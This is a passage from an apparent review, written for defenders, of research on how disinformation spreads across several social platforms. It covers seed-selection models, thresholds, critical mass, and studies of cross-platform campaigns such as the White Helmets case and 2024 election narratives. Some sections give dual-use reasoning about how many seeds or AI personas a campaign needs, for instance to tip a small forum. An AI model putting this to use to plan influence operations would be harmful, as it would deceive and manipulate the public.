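With two networks, the campaign can miss only 400 people, so it has to reach nearly everyone, but with five it can miss more than 3,200, including those who are hardest to influence. Reaching the last few per cent of a population usually takes many seeds, because each added seed influences few new people by then. The number of seeds would therefore probably have fallen a good deal even if influence could not have crossed between networks. A fairer test would have aimed for the same share of the people on the networks each time.

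One result from the same experiment does keep the audience constant, so the improvement is not an artefact of the target. Zhang and colleagues chose seeds to activate 60% of the first network's 4,000 members, then counted how many of those members the same seeds reached as they added other networks. The seeds reached 46% more of them with five networks than with two, and the share of influence that came from outside the first network rose from 39% to 67%. However, each added network also gives about 40% of these members another ten contacts.

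### Holding the number of people fixed

Two studies from the physics of epidemics vary the proportion of shared users while keeping the total population constant. In both, a person who receives a message has some chance of passing it along each link and later stops spreading it, which gives the same final outcome as an independent cascade. Both studies look for the outbreak threshold rather than the number of seeds needed. Above this threshold, a single person chosen at random can start a spread that reaches a sizeable part of a very large network.

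Buono, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues (2013), in *Epidemics in partially overlapped multiplex networks*, join two layers of equal size in which a fraction q of the people in each layer are also in the other. In their simulations the total was always 100,000 people. Every link in both layers has the same chance, T, of passing the message on. The threshold is easy to derive when both layers are random networks whose members have c contacts on average. Somebody who gets the message through one layer can pass it on to about c further people there. With probability q she is a shared user and can also pass it on to about c people in the other layer. On average she therefore activates

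m = Tc(1 + q)

people, and the spread can grow without limit if m is greater than 1. With four contacts per layer, the threshold for T is 25% when almost nobody is shared, 16.7% when half of each layer is shared, and 12.5% when everyone is.

Even a few shared users matter if one platform spreads messages better than the other. Suppose people have six contacts on one platform and four on the other, and T is 20%. On the second platform alone, each person activates only 0.8 others, so every message dies out. The first platform can sustain a spread because each person there activates 1.2 others, and shared users keep carrying the message to the second. Buono and colleagues found that as soon as there are any shared users, the weaker platform has the same threshold as the stronger one. But with few shared users, few messages cross, and each crossing reaches only about five people on the second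 platform before the message dies out there.

In this model, sharing more users raises the average number of contacts per person while the number of people stays constant. In the example with four contacts per layer, the average person has four contacts when nobody is shared and about 5.3 when half of each layer is shared. A single ordinary network with 5.3 contacts per person would have a threshold of 18.75%, so the extra contacts alone account for three quarters of the fall from 25% to 16.7%. If people kept an average of four contacts in total and divided them between platforms, the threshold would fall only to 22.2% when half of each layer was shared, and would return to 25% when everyone was shared.

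*Conjoining Speeds up Information Diffusion in Overlaying Social-Physical Networks* (Yağan, Qian and colleagues, 2011) models a population that talks face to face and in which some people also join an online network. Links in one network may pass messages on more readily than links in the other. In a single random network, a message can spread widely only if each person passes it to more than one other on average. With two networks, the average needed in each falls to 0.76 when 10% of people join the second, 0.59 when half join and 0.51 when 90% do. In another example, a message that each person passes to an average of 1.5 others can reach 58% of the population through one network. It can reach 82% if half the people also join a second network with the same average.

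That increase is large, but adding the same number of links evenly across the original network would have raised the reach to about 85%. Two networks are therefore no better here than one with as many links. Near the threshold, the arrangement of links matters more. When only a tenth of people join the online network, the extra links alone would lower the requirement from 1 to 0.91. The rest of the fall, to 0.76, occurs because those links form a dense group among the people who joined.

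Whether the extra contacts should count as an effect of shared users depends on what a defender wants to know. Someone who joins TikTok usually keeps her contacts on Facebook, so more platforms may well mean more links. But she has no more hours in the day, and Yağan and colleagues assume that joining a second network doesn't weaken any link in the first. If attention is limited, the benefit to an operator will be smaller than these models predict.

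The formula for m also shows why no single percentage can describe how many seeds shared users save. When m is below 1, a seed chosen at random on one platform reaches an average of 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), people, herself included. Suppose people have ten contacts on each platform they use, and compare a case with no shared users to one where 20% of each platform's users are shared:

| Chance of passing along a link | Reach per seed, no shared users | Reach per seed, 20% shared | Fewer seeds needed |
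|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.25 | 1.32 | 5% |
| 8% | 5 | 25 | 80% |

The same overlap barely reduces the number of seeds the operator needs when messages rarely spread, but it cuts that number by four fifths when messages are close to spreading without limit. Above that threshold, a single seed may be enough. These figures apply to random seeds and to targets that are small compared with the audience, and they include the benefit of extra contacts. A defender who wanted to use the 47% figure from Twitter and Foursquare would need to know that messages spread about as easily on her own platforms as in that study, and she can't check this because the study used random weights.

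Shared users reduce the number of seeds needed if exposure on one platform is enough, people always carry a message across, and their second accounts bring new contacts. This conclusion covers only the direction of the effect, not its size. All the studies above assume the first two conditions.

### Choosing seeds by simple rules

Most of these seed numbers also depend on an algorithm with a full map of the networks. An operator without that map might use a simple rule instead, such as recruiting the people with the most contacts. Erlandsson, Bródka and Borg (2017), in *Seed selection for information cascade in multilayer networks*, compared four such rules with random choice. They seeded 1% of the people in each of 17 two-layer networks, gave the message a 1% chance of passing along each link, and scored each rule by how far and how fast the message spread.

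Ranking people by their number of contacts gave the best results and was the quickest to compute. VoteRank came second, but was not significantly worse. In VoteRank, people vote for their contacts, and those close to a seed already chosen lose voting power, which spreads the seeds out. Ranking by contacts did significantly better than k-shell, a popular method for single networks that repeatedly removes the least connected people until only a core remains. Neither k-shell nor a method that looks for users who often appear on the same posts did significantly better than choosing at random.

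Fourteen of the 17 networks came from Facebook pages, with likes as one layer and comments as the other, so most of the "shared users" were people who had both liked and commented on the same page. The results show that a method can lose its advantage when a network has several layers, but they are weaker evidence that this happens across separate platforms.

When people are ranked one at a time, those at the top often share an audience, as Kempe and colleagues saw among prominent physicists. To avoid this in multiplex networks, *Identifying Multiple Influential Users Based on the Overlapping Influence in Multiplex Networks* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2019) scores whole sets of seeds. It adds up how central a set's members are and multiplies the total by the average distance between them. Distance depends on how well each layer spreads messages, so two people with a direct link on a slow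 platform can be further apart than two people separated by several steps on a fast one. In simulations on two artificial and four real networks, high-scoring sets spread messages further than the top-ranked people did.

Czuba and Bródka (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Rank-Refining Seed Selection Methods for Budget Constrained Influence Maximisation in Multilayer Networks*, testing 16 methods on networks with two to 37 layers, using a threshold model. They found no method that always works, though versions of VoteRank usually did best, and the network affected the results more than the method did. This is mildly reassuring for a defender who doesn't know which method an operator uses, because knowing what the network looks like matters much more.

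Czuba and Bródka also varied the number of layers while keeping the same 1,000 people in every layer. As in the other studies, adding layers also added links. When influence in any one layer was enough to activate a person, extra layers helped the message spread, slightly in random networks and more clearly in networks where a few people have very many contacts. But when a person needed sufficient influence in every layer, extra layers made it harder for the message to spread, despite the extra links. Seed sets large enough to activate a whole network under the first rule often started no spread under the second, and the researchers had to test seed sets of 15% to 40% of the population instead of 1% to 30%.

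## How exposures on different platforms add up in one person

Czuba and Bródka's results depended heavily on the combining rule, which determines whether a person's exposures on different platforms together make them active. Researchers have studied three main rules.

Under the any-platform rule, which premise 1 depends on, a person takes up a message once enough of her contacts on a single platform have done so. Kuhnle and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *REM* all use this rule. Under the every-platform rule, she takes it up only once enough of her contacts on each platform she uses have done so. Under pooling, she takes it up once enough of her contacts across all platforms combined have done so.

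Suppose Eva has 5 contacts on platform A and 20 on platform B, and one contact on each platform is active. She takes up a message when more than 15% of the contacts that count are active.

| Combining rule | Active contacts | Does Eva take up the message? | Fewest active contacts that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any platform | 20% on A | Yes | 1, on A |
| Pooling | 2 of 25, or 8% | No | 4, on either platform |
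| Every platform | 20% on A, but 5% on B | No | 5, with 1 on A and 4 on B |

When people respond to the share of their contacts who are active, pooling with the same threshold never activates anyone whom the any-platform rule leaves inactive, as in the lossy networks of Zhang and colleagues. Pooling can activate additional people when they respond to the number of active contacts instead. If Eva needs to hear a story from two people, however many she follows, one contact on A and one on B are enough under pooling but not under the any-platform rule. A model with the any-platform rule can therefore overestimate the number of seeds an operator needs as well as underestimate it.

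### When another platform helps a large cascade

Physicists have worked out how each rule affects large cascades, using a version of the linear threshold model in which everyone has the same fixed threshold. They ask whether a tiny fraction of seeds can activate a sizeable part of a very large network. With a threshold of 18%, one active contact can activate someone with up to five contacts, since one in five is 20%, but not someone with six or more. Cascades fail in networks with too few links because those networks are split into disconnected pieces, and in networks with too many because one active contact is too small a share of most people's contacts.

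Brummitt, Lee and Goh (2011), in *Multiplexity-facilitated cascades in networks*, studied the any-platform rule and found that a cascade that can spread on either platform alone can also spread on the two together. Sometimes a cascade can spread on the two together even when it can't spread on either alone, for example when people average less than one contact on the first platform and more than about six on the second. People with many contacts on the second platform are hard to activate there, but some of them take up the message on the first and then pass it on through both.

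Brummitt and colleagues also took a single network and divided its links at random between two layers. Cascades became possible under a wider range of conditions. The numbers of people and links stayed the same, so the result cannot be due to extra contacts, which complicate most comparisons of one platform with several. It follows from the rule, because each person has fewer contacts on each layer and each active contact is therefore a larger share of them. People may not behave this way, since somebody who has just joined an app, follows three people and sees one of them post a story has still seen only one post.

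With four platforms, a message can cascade even if people wait until more than half of their contacts on one platform are active, which cannot happen on a single network. At that threshold, one person can activate only those who have no other contacts on the platform. In random networks where people average one contact per platform, about 37% (1/e) of contacts have no others there. Someone activated this way has no further contacts on the same platform but averages one on each of the other three, so they activate about 3 × 0.37 = 1.1 people, and the message keeps spreading. With three platforms, they activate 0.74 people on average, and the message dies out. These cascades start among people with a single contact on a platform, so we can infer little from this result about platforms where most people follow many accounts.

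Lee, Brummitt and Goh (2014), in *Threshold cascades with response heterogeneity in multiplex networks*, modelled a population in which some people followed the any-platform rule and the rest followed the every-platform rule. When fewer than about 30% followed the any-platform rule, a second platform made large cascades harder to trigger. When nobody followed it, large cascades were nearly impossible. Premise 1 therefore need not hold for everyone, because a second platform can help if a large minority of people are easily convinced. The 30% figure comes from random networks in which everyone could use both platforms, and it may differ for real audiences.

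When few people followed the any-platform rule, the cascades that did occur spread in two bursts. Lee and colleagues simulated a million people, 20% of whom needed convincing on only one platform. The message first spread quickly, mostly among those 20%, then slowed sharply because the others still needed convincing on both. Once enough people were active, it sped up again. Lee and colleagues point out that defenders could intervene during the slow period. A defender who mistook it for the end of the campaign would miss that chance.

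Under pooling, a second platform can help or hinder a campaign. Yağan and Gligor (2012), in *Analysis of complex contagions in random multiplex networks*, modelled a population with a face-to-face network and an online network that half of the people had joined. Each person became active once 18% of their contacts were active. When people averaged 5.5 contacts face to face and members averaged 1.5 online, the face-to-face network could just sustain a large cascade by itself. Adding the online network, with all links counting equally, made a large cascade impossible because the extra inactive contacts lowered the active share. When both networks averaged only 0.7 contacts, neither could sustain a cascade alone, but together they could. Pooling would therefore tend to make an additional platform hinder the operator when people already have many contacts on the existing ones.

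Yağan and Gligor also let the weight of a link depend on the message, since people may trust friends on one subject and online contacts on another. They gave people an average of three contacts in each network, activated one person at random, and counted how often a large cascade followed. One followed 84% of the time when the message gave face-to-face links four times the weight of online ones, and 65% of the time when both counted equally. A defender who has measured how one story spread across two platforms therefore cannot assume that people will combine exposures to the next one in the same way.

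### Choosing seeds when every platform must convince

If people wait until they hear a message on all their platforms, an operator has to choose seeds differently. Czuba, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested a method for this in *Applicability of the minimal dominating set for influence maximization in multilayer networks*. The method first finds a group that includes at least one contact of every outsider on each platform the outsider uses. No member can be removed without breaking this condition. The method then ranks people by a simple rule, such as their number of contacts, and picks the highest-ranked members of the group as seeds.

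Under the every-platform rule, this improved on the ranking alone at thresholds up to about 40%, and the improvement grew with the budget. The average gain was largest in networks where a few people have very many contacts, at up to 26 percentage points of the people who were not seeds. Simple rankings put most seeds in the well-connected core of these networks, while the new method also places some at the edges, where people would otherwise lack an active contact on one of their layers. Under the any-platform rule, the average gain in the same networks was at most 2 points.

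As in Czuba and Bródka's tests of this rule, the budgets were very large, at 15% to 35% of the population. For an audience of a million people, 15% is 150,000 seeds. In the real networks, some simulated campaigns failed to start even when 30% of the population were seeds. If most people followed the every-platform rule with thresholds like these, a campaign of a few hundred accounts would have almost no chance of starting a large cascade, however well the operator chose them.

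### Hearing it from more than one person

The number of sources a person needs is separate from how exposures on different platforms combine. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion simple if contact with one source can be enough, as with a cold or a football score, and complex if people need contact with two or more sources. If each exposure to a simple contagion has a 5% chance of success, ten exposures to one carrier succeed with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. In a complex contagion, ten posts from the same person count as one source, so they are not enough on their own.

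Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources. Joining a protest or adopting a technology may be worthwhile only when others have done so too. A surprising story is more credible when different people tell it. Seeing friends take part makes an action seem legitimate, and excitement can build in a crowd. Credibility is probably the most relevant of these for a false story about an election. They note that people may not believe gossip until independent sources confirm it.

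Complex contagion would also make shared users less useful to an operator. Centola and Macy showed that it needs wide bridges, meaning several links between the same two groups. If one shared user repeats a TikTok story on Facebook, her contacts there have heard it from only one person. If they need to hear it from two, the story spreads to Facebook only where at least two shared users have contacts in common. This is less likely among the randomly chosen shared users in Kuhnle and colleagues' simulation than among groups of friends who use the same two platforms.

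*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) describes an experiment on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each participant had six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and could sign up for a health forum. Whenever someone signed up, each of their buddies was sent one message. Each of the six trials compared a clustered network, where people's buddies were often each other's buddies too, with a random network of the same size. On average, 54% of people signed up in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and sign-ups spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second message made people significantly more likely to sign up, and a third added a smaller but significant increase. Further messages had no significant effect, though few people received that many.

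These results support reinforcement but not a strict threshold. Every trial began with a single seed, so if everybody had needed two sources, nobody would have signed up. The distinction matters because occasional action below the threshold can reverse Centola and Macy's conclusion. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that links between distant parts of a network then speed up the spread. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of more sources from the effect of more messages, because each buddy sent only one message.

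*Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) came closer to separating them. The researchers used 39 automated Twitter accounts, with about 25,000 followers in total, to introduce eight new hashtags, most of them harmless or helpful, such as one encouraging flu vaccination. Many people followed several of the accounts. The researchers then compared two models of who would retweet. The first gave every exposure the same independent chance of producing a retweet, while in the second the chance depended on how many different accounts a person had seen use the hashtag, and rose most steeply around a soft threshold. The second model fitted better whatever the researchers assumed about how many of the tweets people saw, although its advantage was small if people saw fewer than one in ten.

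However, the two models differ in what they count and in how the chance of a retweet rises, so counting sources may not fully explain the better fit. Also, all the accounts were on one platform, and a person can retweet a hashtag without changing her mind.

### Critical mass

Fixed thresholds also change how much reach each additional seed adds. Suppose 100 people all follow one another, and each takes up a message once 25 others have. With 24 seeds, nobody else joins, so reach per seed is 1. With 25 seeds, everyone else joins, and reach per seed rises to 4. Under diminishing returns the first seeds would add the most reach, but here the 25th adds far more than any of the first 24.

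In that case, dividing seeds between platforms can waste them. If the operator splits 25 seeds between two separate communities of this kind, one on each platform, the campaign reaches only those 25 people. Putting all the seeds in one community would reach 100. But if the same 100 people use both platforms and add up what they see on each, splitting the seeds doesn't reduce the campaign's reach. The value of working on several platforms therefore depends as much on how people combine exposures as on how many people use more than one platform.

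In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) showed in the laboratory that a committed minority can change a group's convention once it reaches a critical mass. They divided 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, random pairs named a picture of a face, earning money if they chose the same name and losing money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began pushing a different one. When the confederates made up less than 25% of the group, only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted it. One group where the new name failed had just one fewer confederate than a group where it succeeded.

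Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to apply everywhere. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports earlier estimates from 3.5% to 40%. In the model that Iacopini, Petri and colleagues present in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), the critical mass can be very small and depends in a complicated way on the size of the groups people interact in. The critical mass also depends on what the minority is trying to replace. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) ran naming games among language models and found that it took a larger minority to overturn a name the models favoured.

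Political opinion differs from these games in more basic ways. Participants had no stake in any name and earned money only by matching their partners, whereas voters have loyalties and gain little by agreeing with a random stranger. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment could make people more resistant to change, although in their model a bias towards the established name raised the critical mass only slightly.

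The confederates also faced no organised opposition, whereas an election has committed people on both sides. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) finds that two committed minorities cancel each other out if they are equal in size, and that the larger wins if they are not. Historical cases of sudden change do not settle which model applies to politics either, because such data do not show which models can predict tipping, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*.

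No plausible campaign could make up a quarter of a national audience, since that would take 250,000 accounts for every million people. But in a forum with 40 regular members, ten personas would make up a quarter, and fewer might be enough if they posted more than everyone else. The experiment paired people at random, so 25% of the members also accounted for about 25% of the encounters, and nobody knows whether the share of members or the share of encounters matters. If critical mass applies to AI-run campaigns at all, it is most likely to apply in the kind of small communities that Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to enter.

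### Several sources or one repeated source

An operator with AI personas can make a single story appear to come from unrelated people on TikTok, Facebook and Telegram. There is little evidence that this persuades people more than repetition from one source, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found across six experiments that people assume a familiar opinion is a common one. They did so even when it was familiar only because one member of a group kept repeating it, and even when they knew that.

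Eyewitness research has directly compared the effects of repetition and the number of sources. Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*, concluded that hearing a false detail more often made people more likely to accept it, while hearing it from more people did not. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) strengthened the contrast between one source and several in their second experiment and still found that the number of sources had no effect. They also combined earlier results, 19 on repetition and only 8 on the number of sources, and reached the same conclusion. In their view, people respond to how easily a claim comes to mind and pay little attention to where it came from.

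These studies measured memories of an event or guesses about what other people think, and political beliefs may behave differently. None of the experiments above, including those by Centola and by Mønsted and colleagues, placed the sources on different platforms. If repetition produces most of the effect, extra personas help mainly by adding exposures, and one busy account that people already follow might work nearly as well. If people instead count sources across platforms, a persona on each of three platforms could together convince someone whom no single persona would.

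## Whether people carry a message from one platform to another

Once a shared user becomes active, however many exposures that takes, she still has to post the message on her other platforms before anyone there can get it from her. Under Premise 2, she always posts it there.

Kuhnle and colleagues justified the premise that people carry messages between platforms by citing automatic posting between connected accounts. They also reproduced 2009 figures to show that platforms shared many users, with 91% of Twitter's users also on Facebook and 20% of Facebook's users also on Twitter. But these figures include people who had not connected their accounts and may never have carried a message from one to the other.

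To spread from one platform to another, a campaign needs people who use both and are in the habit of repeating on one what they have seen on the other. Surveys measure fairly well how many people use both, but there is much less evidence about how often they repeat what they see.

### How far audiences overlap

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that 84% of US adults use YouTube at least sometimes, 71% use Facebook, 50% Instagram, 37% TikTok and 32% WhatsApp. The survey covered 5,022 adults between February and June 2025. The Dallas Express gives its figures for Reddit (26%), Snapchat (25%) and X (21%). The eight percentages add up to 346%, so the average adult uses about three and a half of these platforms.

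The percentages also set limits on how many people use any two platforms. Since 84% and 71% add up to 155%, at least 55% of adults must use both YouTube and Facebook. The overlap can't exceed 71%, because that is everyone on Facebook. The same arithmetic gives these limits for other pairs:

| Platforms | Smallest possible overlap, share of US adults | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube and Facebook | 55% | 71% |
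| YouTube and TikTok | 21% | 37% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 21% | 50% |
| Facebook and TikTok | 8% | 37% |
| Facebook and X | 0% | 21% |

At least 77% of Facebook's users are also on YouTube. The overlap has probably grown in recent years, unless people gave up old platforms as they joined new ones. The Dallas Express reports that between 2021 and 2025 the share of adults using TikTok rose from 21% to 37% and the share using Instagram rose from 40% to 50%, while X fell from 23% to 21%.

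These figures include people who open an app once a month. A story that circulates for two days can cross only through people who visit both platforms in that time. MarketingProfs, reporting on the same survey, says that 52% of adults use Facebook daily and 48% use YouTube daily. Since those figures add up to 100%, the share who use both daily could be anywhere from 0% to 48%. The survey also counts people who only watch or read. Someone who watches YouTube videos but never posts there can carry a story from YouTube to Facebook, but not back.

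### The crossing probability

Min, Gwak and colleagues (2013), in *Layer-switching cost and optimality in information spreading on multiplex networks*, dropped the assumption that a message is certain to cross between platforms. They argued that someone who gets news through Twitter will most readily pass it on through Twitter, because it is already open in front of her. Sending it by email takes more effort, and telling people in person takes more still. In their model, a message is therefore more likely to pass along a link if it reached the sender through the same layer than if the sender has to switch layers.

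When both layers had equally many links, a higher switching cost made large outbreaks harder to start and reduced the number of people they reached. When one layer had three times as many links as the other, a higher switching cost made outbreaks easier to start, although they reached fewer people once conditions for spreading were good. Outbreaks became easier to start because Min and colleagues held the average of the two spreading rates constant, so raising the switching cost also made the message spread more easily within each layer, and it could take off in the one with more links. In practice, the inconvenience of opening a second app doesn't make people more willing to share on the first.

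If the platforms are alike, a model of this kind reduces to a short formula. Let R be the average number of others to whom each person reached passes the message on the same platform, and let s be the share of people who are shared users. The crossing probability, q, is the chance that a shared user reached on one platform passes the message on through another. If she does, she reaches R people there too. On average, each person reached therefore leads to

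R + sqR = R(1 + sq)

further people. This average takes the place of m in the earlier formula for two partly overlapping layers, where the letter q stood for the share of shared users. As long as the new average is below 1, reach per seed is

1 / (1 − R(1 + sq))

The following table uses the new formula to work out how many seeds a campaign needs to reach 100,000 people if half of them are shared users:

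| R | Crossing probability q | Reach per seed | Seeds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 20,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.25 | 16,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 25 | 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.25 | 80,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.43 | 70,000 |

When R is 0.2, a campaign needs only one-eighth fewer seeds even if shared users are certain to carry the message across. As in the earlier comparison, shared users make a large difference only if the message is already close to sustaining itself, so knowing R is at least as important to a defender as knowing the overlap.

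Close to that point, small errors in q also cause large errors in the estimated number of seeds. With R at 0.8, raising q from 0.4 to 0.45 doubles the reach per seed to 50 and halves the number of seeds needed to 2,000. At a q of 0.5, R(1 + sq) equals 1 and the formula no longer applies, because the spread doesn't die out by itself. A defender who knew only that q was between 0.1 and 0.45 would have to plan for anything from 2,000 to 16,000 seeds.

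The formula assumes that everybody who receives the message is new to it. That is reasonable while the campaign has reached only a small part of the audience, but a shared user's Facebook contacts may be the same friends who follow her on Instagram. Chandrasekhar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplexing in Networks and Diffusion*, studied people who are connected through several kinds of relationship, such as lending and giving advice. They showed that this overlap slows the spread of anything that a person can pick up from one contact. If people need several contacts, overlap helps the spread when the chance of passing the message on is low and hinders it when the chance is high. In the example with R at 0.8 and q at 0.4, suppose half of the people whom a shared user would reach on the second platform have already had the message. Each crossing then reaches half as many new people,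 reach per seed falls from 25 to 8.3, and the campaign needs 12,000 seeds instead of 4,000.

The formula also treats the platforms as equal. Suppose R is 0.8 on one platform and 0.2 on the other, with half the people shared and q still at 0.4. A seed on the better platform reaches about 5.5 people in total, compared with 5 if nobody crossed and 25 if R were 0.8 on both. A seed on the weaker platform reaches 2.3, compared with 1.25 if nobody crossed. Most of the benefit in the table therefore depends on the message spreading well on both platforms.

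With more than two platforms, s becomes the average number of other platforms on which each person has an account, and it can exceed 1. If s is 1.5, R is 0.8 and people carry a message to each of their other platforms with probability 0.1, reach per seed is 12.5, twice the value in the table. Carrying messages between platforms could therefore matter even if people rarely do it, provided that they have accounts on enough platforms and are as active on the fourth as on the first.

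### Following stories from one platform to another

To estimate q, a researcher would need to know how many shared users saw a message on one platform and how many of them then posted it on another. Studies that trace messages between platforms usually have data only on the people who posted.

The White Helmets are volunteers who rescued civilians in rebel-held parts of Syria, and a long campaign with support from Russian state media tried to discredit them. Wilson and Starbird (2020), in *Cross-Platform Disinformation Campaigns*, collected English-language tweets about the group from May 2017 to June 2018 and followed their links to YouTube. Of the 97,440 accounts in the cluster hostile to the White Helmets, 2,762, or about 3%, linked to a YouTube video in a tweet of their own. Many others retweeted those tweets, which spread the videos within Twitter but brought no new ones over from YouTube.

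Nobody knows how many of the 97,440 had watched the videos on YouTube, so the 3% is not an estimate of q. Some of the people who posted links had also made the videos. The most influential of them, a journalist, tweeted links to 49 videos, 33 of which were from her own YouTube channel. In the model's terms, she was a seed on both platforms. Her audience also carried her videos across, as 446 Twitter accounts posted links to videos from her channel. Link tracing can also miss crossings. Accounts that supported the White Helmets mostly uploaded video directly to Twitter, which leaves no link to follow even if the same footage is on YouTube.

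Wilson and Starbird (2021), in *Cross-platform Information Operations*, returned to the same tweets to see who had brought in material from five other platforms. They took the 25 posts from each platform that people had tweeted and retweeted most often. For YouTube, 1,085 accounts introduced the 25 videos to Twitter and 8,004 accounts retweeted them. For Facebook, 48 accounts introduced the posts and 1,693 retweeted them. Because this sample includes only the most shared posts, fewer accounts probably shared typical material.

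During six weeks around the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, five accounts sent more than half of the 602 replies in which hostile accounts linked to the 25 videos. Wilson and Starbird (2020) thought many of the dedicated accounts were sincere activists but found some evidence that several belonged to political organisations posing as individuals. In the model, the five accounts were shared users with a crossing probability close to 1 if they were activists, and additional seeds if an operator ran them. Most people in the audience had a crossing probability close to 0. Both studies started from tweets and followed the links outwards, so they captured material arriving on Twitter but not material leaving it.

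Newer studies track stories instead of links, because people often reword a story or post a screenshot of it. Gerard, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Narrative Divide*, used a language model to group posts from Truth Social and X about the 2024 US election into narratives, meaning sets of posts about the same issue or event. They counted a narrative as having migrated if it appeared on one platform at least 24 hours before the other and then gathered at least ten posts on the second. By this measure, 1,552 narratives migrated. Truth Social produced only 1.7% of the posts in these narratives, but 18.9% of the narratives started there. Activity on one platform helped predict later activity on the other to a statistically significant degree in only 238 cases.

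Gerard and colleagues then linked users who discussed the same narratives and found one community with a real mix of people from both platforms. Its 2,864 members, whom they called bridge users, made up 0.33% of all users, yet they introduced about 70% of the migrating narratives to the receiving platform. Four of them made about a quarter of the introductions from Truth Social to X.

Most of the bridge users seem to have posted on only one platform, unlike the shared user of the model. When the researchers searched by hand for 200 of them on the other platform, they found only six, or 3%, who appeared to have accounts on both. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers had already removed pairs of accounts with similar usernames, and their search could not find people who used unrelated names. Even so, it suggests that narratives often reach a new platform through people who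 never posted them on the old one. Those people may have read the story on the old platform, or picked it up from television or a website. The method also favours this result to some extent, since people are counted in the mixed community because they discuss the same things as users of the other platform.

In *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction*, Gerard, Blas and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to X, TikTok, Truth Social and Telegram, using 5.7 million posts from April to November 2024. Of 10,679 narratives, 2,943 (27.6%) appeared on one platform at least 48 hours before they gathered ten posts on another. Most narratives did not visibly cross in this way, although some of these may have appeared on several platforms at nearly the same time.

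The researchers also tried to predict which narratives would appear on another platform within 3, 7 or 14 days. One method they tested was an independent cascade in which each link had a 30% chance of passing on a narrative within a platform and a 10% chance between platforms, equivalent to a q of about a third. It scored between 0.56 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that used only how often narratives had moved between each pair of platforms in the past scored between 0.62 and 0.79. The researchers' own method combined those past frequencies with whether people with similar interests on the other platform were already discussing the narrative, and scored between 0.92 and 0.94.

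The cascade's poor performance counts against premise 2 and the rest of the model, but not decisively. Gerard, Blas and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves instead of fitting them to the data, and they didn't know who follows whom across platforms, so a cascade with better inputs might have done better. Their own method's success doesn't show that people carried the narratives either. They say they cannot distinguish influence between similar users from a common source of news or from coordination.

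One of their cases shows how a story can cross platforms without leaving a usable trace. The false rumour that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets began in local Facebook groups. The system detected it on Telegram on 2 September 2024. On 5 September it began circulating on X as screenshots of Facebook posts, and by 7 September more than 9,000 posts on X had mentioned it. People clearly carried this story between platforms, but a search for shared links would have missed the screenshots. The data also contained no Facebook posts, so Telegram looked like the source.

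A post's success on one platform may be a poor guide to its success on another. Mehmetcik (2026), in *Elite Proxies, Algorithmic Bottlenecks, and Multi-Platform Information Cascades*, took 213 of President Trump's Truth Social posts about the 2026 Iran war and compared the number of reposts each received with the number of responses on X and Bluesky. Reposts explained 14% of the variation in responses on X and 23.5% on Bluesky. These figures may be too high, because Mehmetcik searched only for responses to the 20 most reposted posts but calculated the correlations over all 213, so the less popular posts had little chance of showing any response. The search also capped the number of results, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. More than half of the results from X were copies of a single post by one prominent account, which suggests that the volume there depended heavily on whether somebody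 with a large following took up the subject. A president's posts also reach journalists everywhere within minutes, which few influence operations can count on.

### When the same links appear in several places

Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, searched for coordinated accounts during the US election campaign. They collected posts that contained election keywords in May and June 2024:

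| Platform | Accounts, pages or channels | Posts | Different links |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 178,379 | 6,021,428 | 582,052 |
| Telegram | 15,537 | 4,309,880 | 2,087,078 |
| Facebook | 6,137 | 46,310 | 15,009 |

Links look the same on every platform, so Cinus and colleagues used them to compare accounts. They kept accounts that had shared at least ten different links and left out links that were very common or very rare. They scored every pair of accounts by how similar their links were, giving more weight to rarer links. Finally, they removed weak similarities and poorly connected accounts, raising both cut-offs until the remaining groups became markedly denser. They classed the accounts in those groups as coordinated. They also searched for near-identical wording, but only within each platform, because they considered such comparisons unreliable between platforms.

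Most of the connections between platforms joined X accounts to Telegram channels, in one large cluster that promoted highly partisan and conspiratorial websites. On Telegram, about 1% of channels were coordinated, but they posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated media. Facebook's coordinated accounts remained largely separate. The campaigns may have been run that way, or the data may have been too thin to show connections, since the average Facebook account in the sample had posted fewer than eight times and the method needed ten different links.

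Coordinated accounts received more engagement than others on Telegram and Facebook. On Telegram, their median post drew 297 views, forwards and replies, while more than half of other channels' posts drew none. On Facebook, the median was 317 likes, comments and shares for coordinated accounts and 89 for others. On X, the two groups received similar engagement. The platforms can't be compared because only the Telegram figure includes views. Cinus and colleagues note that coordinated accounts on Facebook may have been reacting to each other's posts. These figures don't show that anyone carried a story to another platform.

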